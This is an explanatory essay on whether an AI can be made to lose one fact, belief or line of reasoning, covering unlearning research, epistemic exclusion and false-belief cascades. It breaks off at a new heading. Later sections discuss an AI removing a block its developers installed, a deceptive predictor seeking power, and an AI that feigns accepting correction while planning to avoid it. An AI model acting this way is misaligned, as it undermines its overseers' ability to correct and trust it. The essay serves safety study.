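# Can one line of reasoning be removed from an AI without damaging the rest?

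## What it means to block one line of reasoning

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes those numbers until the model predicts text well. Developers don't write its facts or steps of reasoning in by hand, so they can't simply delete one. But they sometimes want a gap in what a system can conclude. They might want it to teach biology but be unable to help anyone make a pathogen, or to run a company's correspondence but never work out how to mislead the people supervising it. Some people argue that facts and habits of reasoning depend on one another so closely that a block either badly damages something else or fails because the system rebuilds what the developer removed.

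### World-models and inference patterns

A system's world-model is the learned internal structure it uses to predict facts and events. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses the term for any learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to support understanding, prediction or decisions. Such a representation can be incomplete, just as a mathematical model of the atmosphere covers what matters for the weather and leaves out the rest. Every world-model therefore already has gaps, and the dispute is about creating gaps deliberately.

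In a language model, the world-model is a by-product of learning to predict the next word. The training text describes events, actions and their consequences, so a good predictor tends to acquire internal states that track them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a test for whether a network uses a world-model. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and sends out motor commands. The network uses a world-model if some simple function can read the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's internal state, and if that position is enough to determine how the robot moves. Good performance alone is not enough, because a program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table without having any model of the game. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language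 Models* (2025) describes similar experiments on language models, which altered a model's internal record of where objects stood and found evidence that the model used that record in its predictions.

A planning agent, meaning a system that chooses series of actions to reach a goal, needs to predict what each action would lead to. It can then compare several possible courses by their predicted outcomes, take the first step of the best one, and plan again once it has observed the result. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, treat the world-model of such an agent as an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. They proved that an agent competent at goals with many steps must have learned such an estimate, even if its designers never built one in. The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals.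 Its choices reveal which outcome it treats as likelier, and enough choices pin down the probabilities. If the agent handles chains of up to n sub-goals, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a flawless agent (δ = 0) and chains of 51 sub-goals, the error bound is 0.1 for an event with a probability of 1 in 2. For an event with a probability of 1 in 100, it is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent could be quite wrong about that event and still be flawless at its goals. A system that is competent over long chains must therefore learn the common regularities of its surroundings, but it may not know the rare ones. The proof assumes a finite, fully visible environment with fixed rules, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and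 Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions and also covers less general agents.

World-models contain facts, but they also depend on inference patterns, which are reasoning steps reused across many subjects. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied one such pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February, rather than stepping through the calendar. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the relevant part of one layer, do most of the adding for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours of the day. When the researchers copied the internal state for "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model usually answered February. They then set the output of the 28 neurons to zero and tested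 the model again.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 4% |

Removing these neurons to stop the model working out dates would also remove most of its ability to do arithmetic. But every score stayed well above chance, so the model must have some other, weaker way of getting the answers. Goodfire, the company behind much of this work, suggests in its account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, that the tasks share neurons because training has a limited number of parameters to work with, which favours reusing them across related tasks. The finding covers one model and one kind of step, and it is unknown how far other inference patterns share parts in this way.

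### Four things a developer might block

Arguments about blocking often slide from one target to another, and the targets differ in what they ask of the system.

A developer may want to remove knowledge of a subject, such as the biology behind weapons. This takes out a whole body of facts and skills, but it need not leave the system with any false beliefs. In *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), the AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the title phrase for a restriction that keeps an AI from modelling some part of reality, or from modelling it as accurately as it otherwise could.

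A developer who blocks a belief wants the system to reject a single true proposition, or to accept a false one in its place. New evidence can then contradict what the system believes, which does not happen when the system only has a gap in its knowledge.

A developer may also want to block a kind of thought, whatever its subject. For example, a system that must never plan to deceive its operators still needs to know who they are, what they can see and how people come to hold mistaken views, so that it can explain things to them clearly. The developer wants the system to keep all of this knowledge but never combine it into a plan to deceive them.

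Last, a developer can leave the world-model alone and change an assumption that the system uses only when choosing actions. A juror told to disregard testimony may well still believe it, but must reach a verdict as if nobody had given it. Similarly, an AI might accurately predict how its announcements affect people but choose its actions as if the announcements had no effect. This is easiest to picture in a design like that of *World Models* (2018), which splits an agent into a large network that models the environment and a small controller that picks actions, where the restriction would apply. Ordinary language models have no such division, because the same parameters can serve both prediction and choice.

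### How developers remove knowledge and check the rest

Most attempts fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Unlearning means trying to make a trained model lose particular knowledge or behaviour without retraining it from scratch. The developer picks a forget set, which contains the material the model is meant to lose, and a retain set, which is used to preserve or check everything else. The simplest method runs training backwards on the forget set, so that each adjustment makes that text less probable. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, note that this tends to wreck unrelated knowledge too, so developers usually train on the retain set at the same time.

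The result depends heavily on which examples the developer chooses. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) considers a request that a model stop reproducing a certain song, when nobody knows which training documents taught it the words. It finds that the forget set determines both what the model can lose and what else is damaged. The retain set is even harder to choose. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that it has to represent every fact outside the target, and that no list can cover them all. If the developer leaves out a related fact, the model may lose it along with the target.

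Researchers in this field often use two general checks, perplexity and MMLU. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 6 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely words. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, from school to professional level. Both are averages, so they can hide a large drop in one area. If each MMLU subject counted equally, a model that fell from 65% to the guessing rate of 25% in one subject would lose only 0.7 points overall.

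Perplexity can also stay almost unchanged when a model loses an inference pattern. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied how models reason about what another person knows. In one of their stories, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and does not look inside; the model has to work out that Sam expects chocolate. The researchers looked for parameters that mattered to such stories, excluded those that mattered most to language in general, and altered the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B they changed no more than about four parameters in a million. The average score on the stories fell from 61% to 51%, while perplexity rose only from 6.25 to 6.44. MMLU scores fell in most of the models they tried, and models also became worse at repeating a passage back. The researchers traced the damage to the mechanism that tracks word positions in a text, which is not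 specific to social reasoning. They reported the most harmful alteration they found for each model, so these figures show how much damage a tiny change can do but are a poor guide to the typical effect.

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measures how removing one concept from a model affects its knowledge of others. It defines the ripple effect at distance x as the model's accuracy before the intervention minus its accuracy afterwards, averaged over concepts at that distance in meaning from the removed one. Plotting this effect across many distances shows whether a model that lost knowledge of anthrax also lost knowledge of influenza, vaccines or immunology.

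### Four possible results

Ideally, removal would eliminate the target and change nothing else. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual standard for comparison, a model trained from the start on everything except the data to be forgotten (the forget set). Training such a model is expensive when the model is large. Meeting this standard also doesn't guarantee that the target is gone, because a model that never saw a fact may still be able to infer it from the rest of its training data.

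Collateral damage is the loss of knowledge, reasoning or good conduct that the intervention was not meant to affect. The lost arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B is an example.

A block may also lead an AI to build a substitute that serves the same function as the missing content under another description. Yudkowsky worried that an AI forbidden to model one particular basement would build something else that "played the same role", because doing so improved its predictions about everything around the basement. The AI would not need to want to evade the rule. Barez and colleagues describe a more practical case, in which a model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits reconstructs them from basic programming concepts.

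Surface suppression stops the target from appearing in answers to familiar questions but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks this as the lowest level of unlearning. At the next level, the model's internal traces of the material are weaker, and at the highest, the model behaves as if it had never seen the material. Most methods that adjust parameters against a forget set reach only the lowest level, and reaching the highest is still an open challenge for large models. Some developers aim only for suppression because true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and may make the model less useful (*SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, 2025).

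One intervention can have several of these results at once. For instance, it can damage a model's knowledge of biology in general while only suppressing the dangerous part. Suppression and stand-ins are easy to confuse because the forbidden answer comes back in both cases, but how it comes back gives some indication of which occurred. Barez and colleagues describe models that recovered unlearned knowledge after brief fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text. That text could not have taught them the missing content, so they must have had it all along. A stand-in, by contrast, needs related material to build from.

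### Three claims that run together

The case against blocking usually begins with the claim that knowledge is interlinked. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* uses a pebble as an example. If you falsely tell a geologist that it came from a certain beach, the geologist may see at once that it did not, from signs you never thought to fake. The same essay also shows that some links are much weaker than others. A penny on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, but no astronomer could tell from the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails. One reader objected that even the pebble reveals less than the essay supposes, because electrical forces hold it together, so nearly the same pebble could exist under a different law of gravity. It is hard to deny that everything connects to something, but a developer can learn very little from that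 about any particular gap until someone measures the links.

Facts that are linked in the world may not be linked in the same way inside a network, so those links alone don't show that removing one line of reasoning makes a model less useful. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish between unavoidable and incidental spread of a removal's effects. Some spread is unavoidable because, if a model can rebuild a dangerous ability from harmless fragments, a clean removal has to take the fragments too. Other spread is incidental, as when a method suppresses two ideas together only because they often appear together in the training text. Better methods might eliminate the incidental losses, but the unavoidable ones would remain, and their size will vary from one target to the next.

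The claim that damage cascades goes much further. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky describes how people who deny that humans evolved then have to deny the theory of evolution, and then distort the rules of science that support it. Someone who insists there is a dragon in their garage and is asked for evidence ends up denying that beliefs need evidence. Each step protects the one before it, and the damage spreads from particular facts to general laws to the standards for judging evidence.

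Yudkowsky allows that a false belief does little lasting harm to someone who drops it on discovering the mistake. The trouble comes when the holder protects the belief against every challenge. The cascade claim therefore applies most directly to a system that must keep holding a falsehood as evidence against it accumulates. A system that merely lacks knowledge of a subject has no false belief to protect. Widespread damage can also occur without a cascade. Zeroing 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B hurt four tasks at once because the tasks shared a component, without one false belief leading to another. To find a cascade, an experimenter would have to test related beliefs, general rules and the handling of evidence separately, and see whether damage spreads from one to the next.

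## An AI that must not know about one part of the world

A gap in an AI's knowledge should be the mildest kind of block, because the AI has no falsehood to protect, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make a clean one. His 2015 note on epistemic exclusion covers mathematical as well as physical facts. He added that an AI that can change its own design must also be reflectively stable, meaning that it must not want to model the excluded part, since otherwise it could undo the restriction. He wrote that nobody had yet investigated how to build this, and he gave two examples of why it looked hard.

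### The basement

Imagine an AI that is very good at predicting everything about a house except what is in the basement. But the basement affects the rest of the house. Suppose it floods in one month out of ten. In a month with a flood, a high water bill and damp rooms upstairs each have a probability of 0.9. In any other month, each has a probability of 0.1. Only the flood connects the bill with the damp.

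Before the bill arrives, the chance of damp is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the chance of a high bill is the same. The chance of both in one month is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09. So half of the months with a high bill also have damp (0.09 / 0.18). An AI with the flood in its model gets this answer in two steps. The high bill raises the chance of a flood from 0.1 to 0.5, which in turn raises the chance of damp from 0.18 to 0.5.

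If a developer removes the flood and changes nothing else, the second step has no input, so the AI predicts damp with probability 0.18 regardless of the bill. This makes it worse at predicting the upstairs rooms, which the developer did not ask it to forget.

An AI that continues to learn will find that damp and high bills often occur together, and anything that restores the link between them will reduce its errors. It may acquire an internal variable that is "on" in about a tenth of months and makes both signs more likely. Nothing in the AI labels this variable "flood", but it affects the AI's predictions in the same way the flood did. Yudkowsky was worried about this stand-in. The AI could also learn a direct link, without any hidden cause, by recording that damp accompanies 50% of high bills and 11% of normal ones.

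| What the AI's model contains | Chance of damp after a high bill | Chance of damp after a normal bill |
|---|---|---|
| The flood | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| No flood and no link | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| An unnamed variable that behaves like the flood | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| A direct link from bill to damp | 0.50 | 0.11 |

With only two signs, a direct link takes three numbers to give the probability of every combination of bill and damp. A hidden cause takes five: its own probability and two for each sign. With three signs, both methods take seven. If further signs, such as a musty smell or a noisy pump, bring the total to ten, a full table takes 1,023 numbers and a hidden cause takes 21. So the more traces the basement leaves elsewhere, the more a system with limited room for its model gains by adding the basement back as a hidden cause.

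The gain also depends on how often the basement floods. If it floods only one month in a thousand, a high bill raises the chance of damp from 0.101 to just 0.107. An AI with no concept of basements would predict damp almost as well, so training would do little to make it build a stand-in. This fits the finding by Richens and colleagues that an agent can be competent over long chains of goals while being quite wrong about rare events.

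### The number 333

Yudkowsky's other example is a good mathematician that never knows or cares whether 333 is prime (divisible by no whole number except 1 and itself). It is not prime, because 333 = 3 × 111. The difficulty is that many ordinary skills lead to that answer.

One is casting out nines, a schoolroom check that adds up a number's digits. Because 10 and 100 are each one more than a multiple of nine, 333 equals 3 × 99 + 3 × 9 + (3 + 3 + 3). The first two terms are multiples of nine, and the digits add up to nine, so nine divides 333. A designer could add an exception to the check for this number. But Yudkowsky also asks what happens when someone tells the mathematician to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). The ordinary method gives 300 + 30 + 3, which is 333, so the mathematician sees that 333 is a product. To prevent this, the designer would need another exception in the rule behind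 all long multiplication.

The mathematician could also get the answer by knowing that 336 is 3 × 112 and noticing that 333 is three less, or by trying to simplify the fraction 333/999. It could even count primes. There are 78 below 400, so if it can list 78 without using 333, it can conclude that 333 is not prime. Each method uses a rule that also applies to countless other numbers. Making an exception for one calculation therefore creates a conflict with nearby ones, and repairing that conflict takes further exceptions.

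All of this arises although the mathematician only has to remain ignorant, and never has to believe that 333 is prime.

### What it takes to drop a conclusion

Logicians have a general theory of giving up beliefs. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) studied contraction, an operation that removes a proposition p from a body of beliefs K. Deleting p alone may not be enough, because the remaining beliefs may still imply it. They therefore consider the largest parts of K that do not imply p, where "largest" means that restoring any discarded belief would make the part imply p again. There are usually several such parts, so they select the best and keep only the beliefs that all the selected parts share.

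A related method, kernel contraction, shows more directly what a developer would have to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes it. The method starts from the beliefs that someone holds independently, leaving out those that merely follow from others. A kernel is a set of these beliefs that implies a conclusion p, but would no longer imply it if any one belief were removed. To drop p, the believer must give up at least one belief from every kernel, so that every derivation of p loses a premise.

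Suppose the AI believes that a pipe in the basement burst and that a burst pipe there causes a flood. It also believes that the basement pump is running and that the pump runs only during a flood. Each pair of beliefs forms a kernel for "the basement is flooded", so to stop concluding that, the AI has to give up something from each pair. Gärdenfors proposed keeping general laws, which explain more, and giving up single facts. The AI would then forget that the pipe burst and that the pump is running, and keep everything it knows about plumbing.

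That change would remove little, but its effect would not last. Contraction describes a single change and does not explicitly account for time. If the AI hears the pump again tomorrow, it will at once conclude from the rule it kept that the basement is flooded. Making the exclusion permanent therefore requires removing the general rule as well, or stopping the AI from ever hearing the pump.

The choice is worse for 333, because there are no isolated facts to give up. The product 3 × 111 = 333 follows from the general rules of addition and multiplication, so the designer has to drop one of those rules or add exceptions to it. If the designer counts arithmetic as part of the logic itself, contraction cannot remove the conclusion at all. The theory's Success requirement, that contraction removes p, applies only when p is not a logical truth.

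The theory overstates how certain these losses would be in practice. It treats the believer as a perfect reasoner who already accepts everything that follows from their beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi interprets such a set of beliefs as what a person is committed to, which is far more than they actually believe. Mathematicians know the rules of arithmetic but have never tested most numbers. An AI could likewise keep every rule and never conclude that 333 is not prime. It would lose nothing until a task required that conclusion, such as simplifying 333/999. The designer would then need some way to stop the AI from reaching it each time.

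Some damage is also incidental, caused by the method of removal rather than by any connection between the beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a formal example called severe withdrawal, an alternative to standard contraction. Under severe withdrawal, for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them also removes the other, however unrelated they are. For example, a scholar might believe that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Either giving up the belief about the car would make her lose the one about Shakespeare, or the other way around. The entry calls this highly implausible.

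After contraction, a believer can also still wonder about p. Under full exclusion, the subject would never come up, which economists call unawareness. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that in the standard models of knowledge, given some plausible conditions on unawareness, an agent who is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing. If that described real minds, one gap would destroy the whole world-model. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes the usual reading of the theorem. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that the standard models can represent at least two of them. Other economists have built richer models in which the agent reasons with fewer distinctions than an outside observer does, and can be unaware of some things and still know others. The theorem is therefore weak evidence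 about what would happen to an AI.

### Minds, aliens and cameras

One proposed epistemic exclusion is the behaviorist genie. A genie is an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, a page from a wiki where Yudkowsky set out much of his work on AI safety, describes one that models minds in no more detail than an approved class of simple models allows. Such an AI could not work out how to manipulate its programmers. It would also never simulate a person in enough detail that the simulation might be conscious and suffer, a danger Yudkowsky called mindcrime. It could still be extremely good at physics and engineering.

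Arbital describes this as a very severe restriction. The genie could not help much with research on minds or human values, which its makers might want most. The restriction would also be hard to enforce, because a designer would need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI was modelling a human or something that humans partly affect, such as traffic, prices or the demand for electricity. The AI would therefore find evidence of humans in many other subjects. Arbital suggests two designs. In one, the AI recognises when a problem is about to require modelling a mind and switches to an approved model. In the other, the AI cannot improve itself, uses only known algorithms, and has never had much ability to model people.

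A sceptic replying on the same page doubts that anyone would accept such a loss of usefulness for safety, and argues that if an AI is safe only as long as it does not think about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will probably show up in another way. This is a strong objection to using the exclusion as a main defence. It is weaker when the exclusion is meant to prevent mindcrime, because the harm then lies in the modelling itself and would occur even in an AI with good aims.

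Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends that the first advanced AIs should not think at all about superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) that might exist elsewhere in the universe. The main danger, described in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, arises if an AI's goal refers to the causes of what it senses, such as the wishes of whoever is typing its instructions. A distant superintelligence could run a million simulations of that AI, each with experiences identical to the original's. If the AI considers itself equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, it will put its chance of being the original at about one in a million. It will then conclude that the simulator causes its experiences, and its goal will refer to the simulator's wishes.

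The local AI does the damage itself by modelling a distant mind and predicting that the mind would run such simulations, so no signal has to cross space. An AI that never considered the possibility would be unaffected.

Arbital suggests that this exclusion might do fairly little damage, because nobody has seen any aliens and so leaving them out should not disturb the rest of the model. The basement arithmetic supports this. A hidden cause with no visible signs doesn't affect any prediction, so an AI that leaves it out has no errors to repair. But a capable AI might still arrive at the subject by asking why the sky looks empty when there are so many stars (the Fermi paradox), or by asking what produces its own sensory data. It uses these general habits of explanation everywhere. In this respect distant superintelligences are more like 333 than like the basement, because sound reasoning from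 ordinary premises leads to them.

Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher whom the page credits with noticing the attack, made a similar point in reply. He thought it "pretty futile" to try to keep sophisticated AIs from considering scenarios that humans can imagine, and was much more hopeful about direct remedies. In his view, giving equal weight to all the copies was a failure of learning. An AI that predicts a hundred times that it is in a simulation, and is wrong every time, should learn to stop. The reply on Arbital was that the superintelligence might really run the simulations, since they would take few resources. The belief would then be accurate, and a process that only corrects errors would leave it in place.

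### A predictor with fixed cameras

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe a less exotic version of the same problem in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They consider an AI that only predicts what a data source will show next. They call the source a camera, although for a language model it is the whole process that turns events in the world into collected text. A user puts the AI to work by giving it an observation and asking what follows. For instance, the user might describe a researcher starting a project and ask it to predict the paper that appears a year later.

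Such a predictor needs a model of what its cameras are. The model may define them as particular physical processes, such as the collection of text from certain websites in certain years, or it may leave the origin of the data open and weigh every possible answer. A predictor of the second kind will give some probability to its data coming from a simulation, and whoever runs a simulation can change what happens in it. The predictor could then predict events that only a simulator would cause, and a hostile AI able to run simulations could steer its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture. A predictor of the first kind avoids it, because a camera inside a simulation would not be one of the physical processes it predicts.

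Users cannot fix the open-ended predictor by wording their questions carefully, because anything they describe could also happen in a simulation. Unusual questions make the problem worse by raising the probability that the predictor gives to simulation. Suppose that probability starts at 1 in 10,000. A user then asks the predictor to continue from an event that has a one-in-a-million chance in the real world but that a simulator would be certain to arrange. Given that event, the predictor should put the probability of simulation at about 99%. The initial probability therefore limits how unlikely a scenario the user can safely ask about.

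A model does not need the simulation hypothesis to do well in training, but it will still consider the hypothesis if training produces a general search over explanations for the data. Hubinger and colleagues think that such a search is probably the simplest way for a predictor to represent its cameras. Holding its view of the cameras fixed requires extra content in the model, at least a built-in set of physical possibilities that excludes simulated ones. The researchers worry that training might instead favour a deceptive model, which has a goal of its own and adopts whatever view of its cameras gains it the most power. They suggest keeping data collection simple, so that the correct description of the cameras is short and easy to learn. But they do not expect anyone to be confident of success without tools for inspecting the model's internals.

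This exclusion is much narrower than the others. A predictor with fixed cameras could have the concept of a simulation and accurately predict what philosophers write about it, but it would never use a simulation to explain its own data. This avoids most of the damage caused by deleting the flood. The difficulty arises in training, where the restricted predictor has to compete with a simpler unrestricted one.

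### Would the AI remove the block?

A 2024 essay, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, argues that an AI built not to know about one part of the world would remove that exclusion. The essay accepts that distant superintelligences are a danger to a carelessly built AI and disputes only the remedy. It considers a superintelligence with one narrow task, such as Yudkowsky's example of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate.

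In the essay's scenario, the developers have given this AI good values and a block against thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, a story in which hackers hunt an opponent whose slow replies suggest that he may not be on Earth. It realises that its own position is similar, because it is not human and cannot assume that the beings who instruct it are what they seem. While trying to check, it runs into a strange obstacle whenever it thinks about distant superintelligences in relation to its values. Its makers most likely installed the obstacle to protect it, but an alien superintelligence that had already captured the AI might have installed the same obstacle to hide the capture. Because the AI cares about the real humans, it removes the block to find out, which leaves it with only the defences against exploitation that it designs itself.

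The essay concludes that developers should instead build sound defences, which it calls a logical immune system, into the AI from the start. The AI would have no reason to undo them, because they would help it do its job.

The scenario depends on the AI suspecting that aliens installed the block, but a working block would prevent that suspicion, because it is itself a thought about distant superintelligences and their effect on the AI's values. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because the AI might suspect tampering without any idea of who did it. People who found that they could not think about some subject would want to know why, even if they had no suspect.

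That version requires that the AI can detect the block. Signs that keep occurring together for no apparent reason would reveal the basement. Aliens leave no such signs, but an AI trained on human writing would read many discussions of them and might notice that it could not follow the argument. A predictor that had learned fixed cameras in training would have less to notice, since it could follow all of those discussions without its reasoning stopping abruptly.

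The AI must also be able to change its own design and want to do so. Arbital's genie that cannot improve itself lacks the ability. As for the motive, Yudkowsky had already required that a self-modifying AI not want to model the excluded part. The essay explains why this requirement matters by describing an AI that fails it, but does not prove that no AI could meet it.

The essay's title claims that exclusion is harder than robustness, which has even less support. Defending that claim requires some idea of how hard robustness is, and the author admits to having no idea how to build the logical immune system. The author also concedes that a single scenario is open to obvious objections. Still, the essay identifies a real weakness in any block that works against an AI's other aims. A more capable AI has more ways to find the block and better reasons to investigate it.

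### Good enough in practice

In both of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI must know nothing about the excluded subject and predict everything else as well as possible. He conceded at the end of his note that most people who want an exclusion have a practical reason for it, and that this reason determines how good the exclusion needs to be. They may accept somewhat worse predictions elsewhere, or some leftover knowledge of the subject.

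Whether a stand-in matters also depends on the reason for keeping the AI ignorant. If the owner of the house keeps private letters in the basement, an unnamed variable that tracks water does no harm, because it carries no information about the letters. But if the owner wants to hide the flooding from a buyer who will consult the AI, the same variable defeats the purpose. Similarly, a behaviorist genie could learn that electricity demand rises in the early evening without modelling what any particular person thinks. Such crude knowledge would be of little use for manipulating a programmer, but it would allow many of the predictions that a complete ban on modelling humans would prevent.

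For the predictor, the acceptable level can be stated as a probability. When it assigned a probability of 1 in 10,000 to being in a simulation, a one-in-a-million event was enough to make it almost sure that it was in one. If training had lowered that probability to 1 in 100 million, the same event would raise it to only about 1%.

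## An AI that must hold one false belief

An AI that lacks knowledge of a subject can leave questions about it unanswered, but one that must hold a false belief about the subject has to give answers that much of its other knowledge may contradict. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction for people in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, writing that honesty and silence both carry less risk of unforeseen trouble than an outright lie.

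### Why one lie leads to others

His example is someone who falsely claims to have been on a business trip. A friend asks what the trip was about, so the liar invents confidential negotiations with a major client. The friend is delighted that the company trusts the liar with such work and wants to ring the boss to say thank you, so the liar has to claim that the boss is out of the office. Each answer is easy to give but adds another claim that someone could check.

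*Dark Side Epistemology* describes damage that spreads from facts to general laws and finally to the rules of reasoning. Damage to these rules would be the most serious, because people use the same rules for every subject. The believer in the garage dragon might say that dragons belong to a separate domain where beliefs need no evidence. That exemption does little harm if it covers only dragons. But the believer might instead adopt a general rule, such as "anyone may believe whatever is not certainly false", which would protect their other mistakes too.

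Yudkowsky did not claim that every lie grows in this way. One reader replied that people who deceive others on purpose can be very clever and know exactly what is true. Otherwise, the reader added, a superintelligence would become stupid by lying to its operators. A liar has to keep two stories apart but can still reason from the true one. The cascade is therefore a much greater threat to someone who has to believe the lie than to someone who only has to tell it.

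The other reply, from a geologist, concerned the pebble with the false origin, which in this essay comes from a driveway. The geologist pointed out that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so nobody could tell the difference, although a pebble from a mountain would look different. Yudkowsky added this as a footnote. How many further lies a lie needs depends on the lie, and even someone who has thought hard about the problem can guess wrong.

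### 222 + 222 = 555

Yudkowsky made a related argument about AI in "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. One item concerns corrigibility, which means an AI lets its operators correct it or switch it off. He expects a capable AI to learn general methods for reaching goals, and an AI can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on. Training it to accept being switched off would therefore conflict with the rest of what it had learned. He compared this to getting a system that has learned the general principles of arithmetic from many problems to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. He thought training might achieve this for familiar problems, but the exception would very probably fail on problems far from the training examples.

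The false sum causes trouble as soon as the system applies its other rules to it:

1. Ordinary addition gives 222 + 222 = 444.
2. The special case gives 222 + 222 = 555, so 555 = 444.
3. Subtracting 444 from both sides gives 111 = 0.
4. Dividing both sides by 111 gives 1 = 0.

Multiplying both sides of the last line by any number shows that that number is zero. All numbers are then equal, so any answer to a sum is as correct as any other. To prevent this, the system has to suspend a rule. It could deny that a sum has only one value, or that subtracting the same number from two equal numbers leaves equal numbers. But it needs these rules for all its other calculations.

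The conflict also comes up in everyday sums. Adding 223 and 223 column by column gives 446, but splitting them into 222 + 222 + 1 + 1 gives 557 if 222 + 222 is taken to be 555. For 1,222 + 5,222, the designer has to choose between 6,444, which ignores the special case, and 6,555, which extends it to larger numbers. The mathematician who must never learn that 333 is a product faces similar conflicts, but can at least decline to answer.

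A commenter on "AGI Ruin" described how a capable AI would come into conflict with a required false belief about the sum of 222 and 222. Developers want an AI that corrects its mistakes. If such an AI puts two boxes of 222 bolts together and counts 444, its error correction will push it to give up the false sum. The developers would have to build something that protects both the false sum and itself from this correction.

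Developers also want an AI that finds general principles, and such an AI will look for inconsistencies among its beliefs. It will notice that 111 + 111 = 222 and that four 111s make 444. Even if it never counts any bolts, it will have a reason to change its mind or to run an experiment.

The AI might then settle the conflict by using two kinds of arithmetic. It would treat this one question as a memory game in which people expect the answer 555, and give that answer whenever they asked, but it would use 444 when it made plans. The training would appear to have worked in the developers' tests, but the AI's plans would be the same as before. Similarly, an AI trained to be corrigible might say it accepts correction but plan to avoid it.

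### Can an AI just store the exception?

In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Observations test beliefs as a group, so when an observation conflicts with them, people can choose which belief to give up. Someone who counts 444 bolts can still believe the false sum by deciding that they miscounted, or that bolts disappear when boxes are combined. Quine added that any belief can be revised, and that people tend to change their beliefs as little as possible overall.

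If Quine is right, an AI could keep the false sum without its arithmetic breaking down, but it would have to adjust other beliefs. It could dismiss a single count of 444 as a miscount. After a thousand such counts, it would need a general explanation, such as a law about disappearing bolts, and that law would lead to wrong predictions about other things. This is the second stage of Yudkowsky's cascade. Keeping the false sum would soon require a bigger change than giving it up, so the tendency Quine describes, to disturb as little as possible, would favor giving it up.

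A system that does not look for explanations can avoid all of this. A programmer could add a line to a calculator so that it shows 555 for 222 + 222. The calculator would then get only one of the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers wrong. It would still give 446 for 223 + 223, because it never compares one answer with another. The proof that 1 = 0 does no harm to a system that never works through it. People also store exceptions without extending them, as when English speakers say "went" without doubting "walked".

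Yudkowsky's argument is about a system that has learned the principles behind arithmetic, so the calculator does not refute it. A real AI may fall somewhere between that system and the calculator. Llama-3.1-8B reuses 28 neurons for its sums, which suggests a general method, but it could still add to some extent without them. Only experiments can show whether such a system would store a false fact as an exception or draw conclusions from it.

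The comparison with corrigibility has another weakness. Accepting correction is a preference about what to do, and nobody has proved that it contradicts good reasoning, whereas it is easy to prove that 222 + 222 = 555 contradicts the rest of arithmetic. Yudkowsky reported that he and his colleagues had tried and failed to find a coherent mathematical description of an agent that would let people switch it off but wouldn't try to make them do so. Critics reply that this work considered only agents that maximise expected utility (the average value of possible outcomes, weighted by probability), and that capable AIs need not work this way. If the critics are right, corrigibility may be much easier to combine with general reasoning than a false sum is with arithmetic.

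### Editing one fact

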